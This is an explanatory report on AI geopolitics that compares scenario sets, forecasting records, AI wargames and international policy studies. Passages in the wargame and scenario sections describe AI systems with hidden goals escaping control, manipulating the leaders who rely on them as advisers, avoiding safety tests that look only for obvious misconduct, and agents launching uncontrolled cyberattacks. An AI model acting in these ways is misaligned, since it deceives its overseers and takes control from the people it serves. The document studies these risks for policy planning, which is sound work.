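| Free-for-all | Quickly copied | Not verifiable | Whoever puts AI to use fastest, including criminals | Anyone can download a model that matches the best private ones at cyberattack, and talks on inspection collapse |

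In the inspected-leader world, AI has sped up AI research so much that China cannot catch the United States. American leaders could refuse all limits, but they worry that a frightened China will attack their data centres, so they let Chinese inspectors confirm that the most dangerous projects have stopped, and they share medicines and software in return. The arrangement is unequal, and a later president could end it. China would know quickly, but might not be able to do much about it.

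In the fortress scenario, which Katzke and Futerman fear in *The Manhattan Trap*, the American lead is just as long, but China cannot tell whether a data centre is being used to design drugs or plan a first strike. China has to assume the worst, and so do American officials who detect Chinese hackers in the power grid. Because the American project is secret, Congress and the courts have little control over the people who run it.

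In the shared-limits scenario, no country stays ahead for long, so each is more willing to accept a cap on training. Inspectors can enforce the cap by tracking large collections of chips, which gives influence to the countries that make chips and chip-making machines. The cap is most vulnerable to a government that refuses to join, because if that government trains a forbidden model and puts it online, everyone else can have a copy within a day.

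In the free-for-all, a crash programme to build AGI makes little sense because the winner's advantage would last only a few months. Governments compete over factories, armed forces and public services instead. But nobody can credibly promise to hold back a dangerous model, and small groups can obtain one. Countries with good defences do well, while those with old software and few engineers do badly.

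At the end of 2026 the world looks most like a free-for-all, since followers have usually caught up within months. But automated research could lengthen the lead, which would make the fortress the most likely result unless verification also improved. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that by the time such uncertainties are resolved, countries may have neither the time nor the goodwill to set up international governance. This is a reason to consider all four worlds before knowing which one is coming.

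The two uncertainties are also connected, so the worlds are not equally plausible. If the best models need millions of chips in a few data centres, followers will struggle to copy them and inspectors will find the sites easily. If researchers learn to train such models on a few thousand chips, copying gets easier and inspection harder. The inspected leader and the free-for-all are therefore somewhat more likely than they would be if the two uncertainties were independent.

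### How do the four worlds compare with published scenarios?

The free-for-all closely resembles "Open Frontier", one of the five worlds in the Government Office for Science set. There, free models have nearly caught up with private ones by 2030, attackers have the advantage over defenders, and China is the main supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe. The fortress has more in common with "Take-Off", in which a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, although China is close behind. The United States also leads in the other three British scenarios. In "Transformation Economy", just two American companies supply most users, and free models trail by about 18 months. In "Augmented Growth", several American companies build the leading systems. In "Slow Burn", where progress slows after 2028, the American lead is narrow and China's factories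 and cheap energy matter more.

None of the British scenarios contains an agreement that countries can reliably verify. In the most cooperative one, "Augmented Growth", allies share safety standards for the most capable systems, but compliance is difficult to check and countries increasingly suspect each other of cheating. A department that tested its plans only against these scenarios would not consider what to do if inspections worked.

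The two-axis matrix also has gaps. It leaves out unemployment, which rises to recession levels in "Transformation Economy". It is also based on the assumption that people control AI. In "Take-Off", however, the leading system has hidden goals and manages critical infrastructure, so the column showing who holds power would need a different entry. Adding control of AI as a third axis would be the best improvement, though it would double the number of worlds to eight.

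International bodies have used simpler sets of scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) drew on expert interviews, horizon scanning and past trends to write four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the systems of 2030 range from ones that need detailed help with tasks lasting hours to ones that match or surpass people at cognitive work. Analysts can use these scenarios to check whether a policy depends on fast progress, but not to study which country leads or whether countries cooperate, because the scenarios differ only in AI capability.

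The OECD scenarios also show how quickly such work becomes outdated. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and thought AI might plausibly stay at roughly the level it had reached by then until 2030. AI has already passed that level. Even the slowest scenario in the British set, which was published in June 2026, ends with systems substantially more capable than those available at the time.

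### Does foresight improve judgement?

A few researchers have tested scenario planning in experiments, with mixed results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, reported that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after constructing scenarios. This is an improvement if they were overconfident before, as most people are. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to how a problem was worded.

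In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, however, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that political experts' forecasts got worse after they thought through many possible futures for a country. The probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%. The decline was largest among open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters.

These findings are compatible. Imagining more futures makes people less sure of any one forecast, but it also makes each imagined future seem more likely than it should. Scenarios therefore seem better for finding a plan's weak points than for estimating probabilities. None of these experiments tested whether a government that uses scenarios makes better decisions about AI, and results from students in a classroom may not apply to a national security council.

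Overconfidence is common in forecasts about AI. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. One question was how an AI system would rank in a programming contest. Many of the ranges were so narrow that at most half of the participants could be right, whatever happened.

Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

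| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
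| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The errors arose partly because AI progress sped up in 2024 and forecasters were unsure whether this would last, so many of Todd's predictions were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has not been one.

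Some groups did better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in an earlier survey about the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Those participants were forecasting about a year ahead, while Todd's predictions for the end of 2026 were made further in advance. Forecasts were least accurate for breakthroughs, which the AI researchers expected decades later than they came.

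The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, did better than most of the formal forecasts. It tells a detailed story of AI development that speeds up until it escapes human control. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. The story even underestimated how much AI companies would earn. In it, the largest is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But picking out a successful scenario afterwards repeats the mistake of the Shell story, because many people wrote scenarios about AI and one of them was bound to be close. The stronger lesson is that planners who leave out such a fast scenario because most experts think it unlikely may be unprepared for what happens.

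In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They describe how unstable such dates are. In one large survey, the median year in which experts expected machines to outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before. The answer also depended on the question. The same experts put the full automation of human labour in 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to be better at every task.

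### What can go wrong with scenarios?

A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right, because relations could break off for many reasons besides Poland. An official who reads a detailed account of a Chinese AI breakthrough may overestimate its likelihood in the same way.

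Organisers can reduce this effect by writing several scenarios in equal detail and asking separately for probabilities that must add up to 100%. The Government Office for Science and the OECD assign no probabilities. That avoids false precision, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and if it isn't given probabilities, it will rely on unstated assumptions about how likely each danger is.

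Organisers also decide which questions the scenarios answer. An organiser who believes states are racing will choose axes about who wins, and one who fears loss of control will make every scenario end that way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators of their own exercise pushed the stories in particular directions, because they had helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves, recruited new facilitators through their professional networks and written up the results.

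Involving a wider group helps keep scenarios from reflecting only a few people's assumptions, as does publishing how the group made its choices so that others can disagree. The Government Office for Science separated job losses from AI adoption in its scenarios after peer reviewers commented on an earlier version. Rival organisations can also write competing sets of scenarios, and a policy that does well in all of them is less likely to depend on one group's assumptions. However, experts from the same professional circles may still leave out the same things.

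Finally, it is hard to show that a set of scenarios was wrong. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all its scenarios, so almost any outcome would fit. It is reasonable to judge scenarios by whether they improve plans, but this is hard to test because departments rarely record what they would have done without them. A government could test it by giving the same decision to two teams, only one of which used scenarios, and comparing the results a few years later. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of games so that researchers can look for patterns across many of them.

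Planners can also commit in advance to reconsidering a government's plans if certain observable events occur. Sarma and colleagues, who propose such triggers, suggest that anyone still planning for slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research. The early signs in the matrix could also serve as triggers. If the gap between American and Chinese models reached 14 months, a government that had prepared only for the free-for-all would have to reconsider its plans.

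Good foresight work may also have no influence. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) identifies eight foresight methods in national AI strategies, with scenarios especially prominent in Europe. Countries where the state directs development used less sophisticated methods but tied the results more closely to their plans. Sarma and colleagues say that officials ignore forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their decisions would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how long the American lead would last with and without stricter export controls.

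## What happens when people act out an AI race?

In an exercise, the players decide how each country responds to the other, whereas the writer of a scenario or formal model decides this in advance. Players may bluff, panic, misread each other or try something the organisers never considered. The US government has used exercises on AI for this reason. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a planning process in 2022 in which officials met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, so the public evidence comes from researchers' own exercises.

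One of the fullest public records of people acting out an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that grew out of role-plays by Oxford and Cambridge researchers in 2017. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They released their study in 2024, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2025. The game is meant to explore plausible futures and to make players aware that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

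### The rules of Intelligence Rising

The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, each team divides its research capacity among AI projects and gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to a naval blockade. All the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out the combined results.

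Teams can keep moves secret, so a company can sign a treaty that limits its research and continue that research in private. The facilitator decides whether an action succeeds by looking at each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, influence, military strength and hacking ability), and often by rolling dice.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances must come before others. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New products create problems such as disinformation or unemployment, which lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them. The fourth and highest level is what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can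 build it either as AGI that pursues goals or as a broad collection of AI services.

A team that deploys one of these top-level systems rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 80% if one team deploys, 64% if two do, and 51% if three do.

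### What did the players do?

Most teams grouped themselves by nationality. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the organisers had introduced them as separate teams. The American government spent its early turns trying to win over the American companies, which often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. These companies also deceived their government more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. Late in the game, China tended to nationalise its company, while American companies more often partnered with their government and kept the final decision about deployment. A formal model that treats each country as a single player would therefore describe China's behaviour in the game better than that of the United States.

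Companies told governments how important safety was, then put most of their research into capabilities until the top level was close. Governments were slow to respond. Some government players were still working on misinformation when companies were already trying to automate most jobs. Global stability typically started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Theft was among the most common events in all the games. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, so the AI leader could suddenly lose its advantage if the other bloc stole its model. Some teams discovered in the last few minutes that, despite their other precautions, they had left their own computers unprotected.

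Several teams often reached the top level together on the final turn, which the facilitators describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This is weak evidence against a first-mover advantage in AI, because the facilitators caused some of the close finishes themselves. They sometimes announced a breakthrough by an outside laboratory, which gave every team the same opportunity. The speed at which Chinese companies have caught up with American ones is better evidence that leads are short.

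In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Most of these attacks seem to have been cyber operations, but some games ended in military conflict, and in a few, someone used nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman predicted this kind of attack in *The Manhattan Trap*. The facilitators say running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI.

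Real leaders probably would not attack as readily as players did. A player who orders a missile strike ten minutes before the end of a game kills nobody and does not have to live with the consequences. The players' motive for attacking is more believable than how often they attacked. Players who were behind expected the winner's AI to spread the winner's values and end their own state's independence, so they felt justified in striking first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that both democratic and authoritarian governments will survive, whoever builds the technology. They also say they do not know what would stop a winner from breaking such an agreement.

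In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. This set American companies back and made the world less stable, but AI development went on.

### Why did last-minute deals fail?

When the two governments negotiated in the closing turns, they usually ran out of time before they found terms both could accept. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build the top-level system together, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with a lot of AI capacity chose to cheat.

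Games went best when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then agreed on strict verification, though even then the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

Facilitators told players that cheating would be harder if the parties had put more effort into checking, so the rules partly guaranteed that verification would help. The more informative result is that players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, even though many of them worked in AI governance or were training to do so, and even though secretly breaking promises was common in most games.

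No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Yet many of the players were unusually worried about AI. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is widespread. A chief executive who thinks the risks are exaggerated seems even less likely to delay than these players were.

The end of the game may also explain it. A team that waits on the final turn gains nothing, because it has no later turn in which to deploy a safer system. Cooperation often breaks down in repeated games when the players know which round is the last. Neither real leaders nor the countries in RAND's formal model know this.

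Some teams paused before anyone reached the top level, and this often prevented a catastrophe. So players could stop when they still had something to gain later. Organisers could test how much the final turn matters by ending some games at a random moment and comparing how many teams choose to wait in those games and in the others.

### How reliable is the record?

After each game, the facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking how prominent 11 themes had been. They did this for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports on about a quarter of the games, but otherwise they relied on memory. To reduce the influence of any one person, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run the games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. The three facilitators listed their observations separately before grouping them together, although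 by then they had been exchanging lessons for years.

As a result, the study contains few counts. "Quite a few" attacks by the runner-up could mean 8 games or 20. Wars and betrayals are also easier to remember than quiet progress in negotiations, so the record may exaggerate how often things went wrong.

The facilitators had also designed the game and written the study, and their rulings affected what happened. TIME describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. When no team spent anything on safety research, he told them that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model escaped and killed everyone. The players made these choices, but the rules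 and the moderator determined the consequences.

Gruetzemacher told TIME that players should leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A game can give players that sense and still be a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

The race is also built into the rules. Teams' victory conditions include building up military or cyber power, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. A team cannot win by using AI well in its hospitals. The players' racing is therefore almost no evidence about whether governments will race, although it may be some evidence of where racing leads.

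In 2019 the game's designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly to shock players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar when advanced AI arrived. By 2024 they thought this pace had been surprisingly accurate.

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 6 elsewhere in Europe, 1 in Singapore and 8 entirely online. None took place in China. Participants mostly heard about the game by word of mouth and tended to be young, well educated and well off. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This made the moves more realistic, but it also meant that many players probably started with similar beliefs.

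This matters most for the games' portrayal of China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American one. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But they were watching mostly Western players imagine Chinese leaders, and even the Americans among them struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. That difficulty also makes it hard to interpret the finding that agreements tended to collapse when a Republican president replaced a Democrat.

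### Do teams without AI matter?

In early trials, before the game had fixed rules, the organisers added teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed a company that did. These teams had few useful moves and usually didn't change the outcome much. If the same is true of real countries, the two-country picture leaves out very little.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, without saying how many trials they ran or who the extra teams represented. They suggest that other actors might have only a marginal effect in reality, but still recommend a larger wargame with many more of them.

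The extra teams might have seemed unimportant because the game is about who builds top-level AI and whether it is safe. A team that cannot build AI has little influence on either if the story starts in the laboratories. It might have much more influence in a game about who supplies the chips, buys the products or hosts the inspectors.

The later games also suggest a drawback to leaving out other actors. Taiwan was the main reason for using military force before the final turns, but nobody played Taiwan. A Taiwanese team could have tried to trade chips for protection or threatened to disable its factories if China invaded.

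The designers also misjudged start-ups. They built the game around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as outside shocks, but by 2024 they acknowledged that start-ups were producing many of the best systems. A player the designers consider secondary can become central within four years, so a few early trials are a weak reason to leave a player out of the game.

The trials support the narrower point that once AGI is only months away, a government with no AI companies, chips or data centres may have little left to bargain with. It would have to exert any influence earlier.

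### RAND's crisis meetings

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, with no rival team to play against. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and they discuss what to do. In the second turn, they receive news that changes the situation and recommend to the president how to respond.

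Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND uses this format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government will probably make much of its policy in response to crises. RAND therefore looks for the questions, capabilities and plans that officials would wish they had prepared. Because players need no preparation, RAND can repeat each scenario with different groups. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

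Since the organisers write China's moves in advance, these exercises cannot show how China would respond to an American decision. They are more useful for finding out why people with the same information give different advice. RAND has published results from several scenarios, including the robot one. Among its other reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers competing AGI programmes, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic.

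| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What the players' advice depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Intelligence agencies report a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and how dangerous AGI is |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A massive cyberattack hits the United States. About a week later, officials trace it to AI agents that nobody controls | Who was behind the attack |
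| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 participants | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether AI transforms the biological threat or only adds to it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue attackers |

In Two Moonshots, players often agreed on ways to help American companies, such as more investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China, and their beliefs about AI explain much of the disagreement. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up the American one. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Beliefs about first-mover advantage also affected how seriously players considered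 steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

The same intelligence briefing therefore led to opposite recommendations, as can happen in RAND's formal model. The players seem to have understood the problem, since they wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true and whether the advantage would last.

Predd and colleagues do not say how many players took each view. RAND also chose participants for their careers and knowledge, so their opinions may not match those of the officials who would make the decisions. And it is hard to tell from a discussion whether a player's belief led to the recommendation or the other way around, because somebody who already wants to confront China has a reason to believe that being first is decisive.

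An alternative conditions game could help to show whether beliefs about first-mover advantage cause the groups' advice or only justify it. RAND could tell half the groups that rivals will catch up within three months and the other half that rivals will need ten years. If both halves gave the same advice, the beliefs would probably be a justification.

Two Moonshots also assumes a Chinese crash programme, though there is little evidence that one exists. Players could doubt that China would reach AGI in 12 months, but they were told that it would try. Playing the game is a reasonable way to prepare for such a programme, but it isn't evidence that one is likely.

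The Robot Insurgency scenario shows the danger of looking for a foreign rival behind every crisis. In its first turn, a cyberattack occurs and nobody knows who launched it. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. If officials wrongly blamed China and retaliated, they could start a war with a country that the same AI agents were attacking, and the agents would keep spreading. The scenario has become easier to imagine since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

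Many players thought the government could do almost nothing about such agents once they had spread. They wanted it to prepare with faster analysis of AI systems, which would probably require help from AI companies, and with secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. They also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, including robots. The runs showed that officials would need to identify the attacker quickly, but four runs are too few to estimate how often officials would get it wrong.

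The Viral Uplift players disagreed about the nature of the threat but ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. A government has to detect an outbreak whether a laboratory accident or an attack caused it. People can therefore agree on what to buy in a crisis even when they disagree about whom to blame or restrict.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that international talks were too slow once the crisis had begun, and that governments had to rely on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. Participants in Intelligence Rising also struggled to make deals at the last minute. But short exercises make diplomacy look slow whatever the subject, because participants have only an afternoon to negotiate a treaty that would take two years.

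The exercises are also less independent than they look. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for the early work on Intelligence Rising. RAND's centre has accepted gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors with similar concerns, although RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. People who think AGI is far away or will be easy to control have had less of a role in designing these games.

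### What if only one government wants to stop?

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has a tabletop exercise in which somebody plays the AI systems and draws their goals at random. The goals may match what the developers wanted, conflict with it, or do some of both. Two of these games are worth comparing because the cautious government was American in one and Chinese in the other.

In the first game, "Plan A", the American leadership was much more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and people easily kept control. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the worried and competent one, and it wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. The American government, the companies and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected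 them to in reality, and the AI systems easily took over.

One participant in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. If China rejects a pause proposed by the United States, it has to keep racing against a country with far more computing power, so it has reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. In "Plan A", China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil did not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the pause, American leaders can refuse and expect to win, as long as they are willing to risk losing control of AI. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government had little to offer them.

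Roussel and colleagues find that a country with a large lead tends to become more cautious, but their formal model assumes that both countries care equally about avoiding a catastrophe. In "Optimal China", the leading country cared less, so its lead made it harder to stop.

Two games are weak evidence, and these two differed in more than the nationality of the cautious government. The AI's goals came from a random draw. "Optimal China" also began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to gain influence. Another participant thought China was in a difficult position but could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to play again to test that. The argument about bargaining power may well be right, but it depends on who has the AI chips, and someone could have made it without playing a game.

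The game was more useful for raising an event that few people would have planned for. During "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. This made Taiwan more important, although nothing there had changed. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 30 months of Taiwanese production, one month's output adds about 3% to it. If missiles destroy two-thirds of those chips, the same output adds 10%, and whoever receives it gains much more on everyone else.

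The AI systems also won partly by giving advice. Every important leader had come to depend on AI advisers, and the systems exploited disagreements between people to achieve their goals. Safety tests at the American companies missed the danger because they looked for obvious misconduct, which the AI avoided. The game doesn't show how persuasive a real system would be, because a human player decided what the AI would try and the other players decided whether to go along with it.

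The organisers could learn more by playing "Optimal China" ten or twenty times, with specialists on Chinese politics in the Chinese roles, and starting half the games two years earlier. If China got its pause in the games that started earlier but not in the others, the nine-month start would explain the defeat better than the shortage of chips.

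## What changes when countries and institutions beyond the United States and China are counted?

Most accounts of an AI race describe two competitors, although the result will affect nearly 200 governments. In early trials of the game Intelligence Rising, teams without advanced AI rarely changed the outcome, but real governments also sell chips, buy AI products, write rules and deal with the damage when an AI system goes wrong. Counting them changes the analysis if their goals for AI differ from those of the two leaders, or if they can influence the leaders.

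### The Cambridge document studies

The AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge has studied the official documents of international bodies to learn what they want from AI. Its director, Verity Harding, criticizes race rhetoric, and the project openly aims to challenge the "AI arms race" narrative.

In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding analysed 714 policy documents dated from 2016 to March 2024. The OECD had published 363 of them, the military alliance NATO 145, the World Trade Organization (WTO) 143 and the UN 63. For a second study, *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), they chose four bodies with mainly non-Western members and collected 327 documents:

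- 99 from the African Union
- 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific
- 71 from the G20, a group of major economies

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), an update published in July 2026, refers to 1,041 documents from nine bodies. That total is the sum of the two earlier studies, which covered eight bodies, so the update adds no new documents. All the documents predate DeepSeek's R1 and the White House's action plan.

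The researchers used a customised version of ChatGPT to read each document, attach short labels to passages about AI and group similar labels. For example, it labelled a passage from a Chinese letter to the UN about obeying other countries' laws "AI and Sovereignty". The researchers then checked the quotations, developed broader themes by hand and mapped which bodies shared which themes.

They had expected rivalry to divide the organisations, but found that their approaches mostly complement each other. The UN works on human rights and development, the OECD advises governments on policy, the WTO deals with trade in technology, and NATO sets principles for military use. Turobov and colleagues propose that countries start cooperating in five areas where the benefits are clear and the security risks comparatively small:

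- **Environment:** AI can monitor pollution and save energy. The OECD reports a 15% improvement in fuel efficiency at trucking companies.
- **Health:** AI can watch patients' data for signs of a life-threatening condition, and it helped researchers analyse studies of COVID-19.
- **Education:** AI can match teaching materials to each student, provided that developers train it on data from varied backgrounds.
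- **Agriculture:** Mobile services can send farmers weekly advice and prices from the nearest markets.
- **Cybersecurity:** Countries can share experience, code and possibly data about attacks that threaten all of them.

Success in these areas would, they hope, build enough trust for countries to cooperate on harder ones.

### Can different rules give the same protection?

The second study adds the idea of functional equivalence, where governments accept each other's rules if these give the same protection, even when the rules differ. Suppose a bank's lending software rejects women more often than equally reliable men. One country might fine the bank, and another might make it test the software before using it. If both methods would find and correct the fault, each country could accept software that the other had approved. The European Union is stricter about personal data and requires another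 country's law to be similar enough to its own. After seven years, the EU had approved only 25 countries.

Turobov and colleagues apply the idea to several problems, including bias and transparency.

| Body | How it would reduce bias | How it would make AI transparent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APEC | Try out rules in small, supervised pilots | Have officials consider whether AI suits a decision, and keep people in charge |
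| ASEAN | Build in safeguards against discrimination | Tell people when AI plays a part in a decision |
| African Union | Close gaps in gender, income and location | Use AI that fits African cultures and aims |
| G20 | Train AI on data from many languages and cultures | Follow shared, non-binding principles |

These methods probably don't give the same protection. A woman who learns that software rejected her loan application still doesn't know why, and a promise that AI will fit her culture gives her no way to appeal. The evidence that the methods are equivalent comes from what the bodies wrote, so it shows similar aims rather than similar results. A better test would give regulators in several countries the same faulty software and see which of them found the fault.

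The idea is weakest on data. The African Union and ASEAN want governments to control their own populations' data, while APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely. Turobov and colleagues concede that nobody can merge these positions into a single framework, but still call them functionally equivalent because each suits its members' needs, which is a much looser meaning of the term. A rule that keeps medical records in the country does not protect patients in the same way as one that lets them be sent abroad. The more practical proposal is "data bridges", under which countries share data for agreed purposes, such as tracking a pandemic, and keep control of the rest.

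The second study also raises a problem that a two-country analysis would probably miss. In Southeast Asia, about 117 million people make their living from tiny businesses, many of them informal. Employment law cannot protect a street vendor from an unfair credit score, because the vendor has no employer. Regulators would have to set rules for the credit-scoring software instead.

### How much does the agreement prove?

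Using ChatGPT for the analysis is a weakness, but it would introduce too few errors to change a broad finding. In a trial on the UN documents, described in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024), the model made an error about once every 15 to 20 documents, either choosing the wrong label or making up a quotation from its own summary. At that rate, the full collection would contain 50 to 70 errors, and the researchers checked quotations by hand.

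A harder problem is that the model had to invent its own categories. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* and found that several matched experienced people when they worked from a fixed list of categories. But they cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 had to create its own categories. Only 31% of them matched the ones people had chosen, and the researchers judged 42% unreasonable. Newer models would probably do better, and somebody could repeat the analysis with one because the Cambridge project has published its datasets.

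A bigger reason for caution is that diplomats write joint statements that every member can sign, so the documents tend to leave out whatever the members disagree about. In the second study, a theme counted as a priority for a body once it came up eight times. All four bodies shared ten themes, including "international cooperation", "digital transformation" and "policy development". Almost any organisation that discussed AI for a decade would mention such themes eight times.

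The bodies also did not reach their positions independently, although Turobov suggests they did. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD in 2019, and seven of ASEAN's members also belong to APEC. The 62% figure does not support the claim that a "global majority" with that share of the world's economic output rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing. It is APEC's share, and APEC includes both the United States and China, which together produce more than 40% of world output.

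NATO's documents don't reject the race framing. One describes "the most intense technological race" in recent history, and NATO treats its technological edge as essential to defence. The Cambridge studies are therefore better evidence that governments compete and cooperate at the same time than that the race is imaginary. Turobov accepts that competition is real and will continue.

A separate project gives firmer evidence that other countries want different things. *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) describes a computer analysis of AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. EU members form a group that tries to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries form one that builds on existing digital infrastructure. The United States and China do not group with any other country, and their strategies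 focus mainly on global dominance, research and scientific expertise. Most international organisations do not group with countries either, which suggests that their statements are a poor guide to their members' plans.

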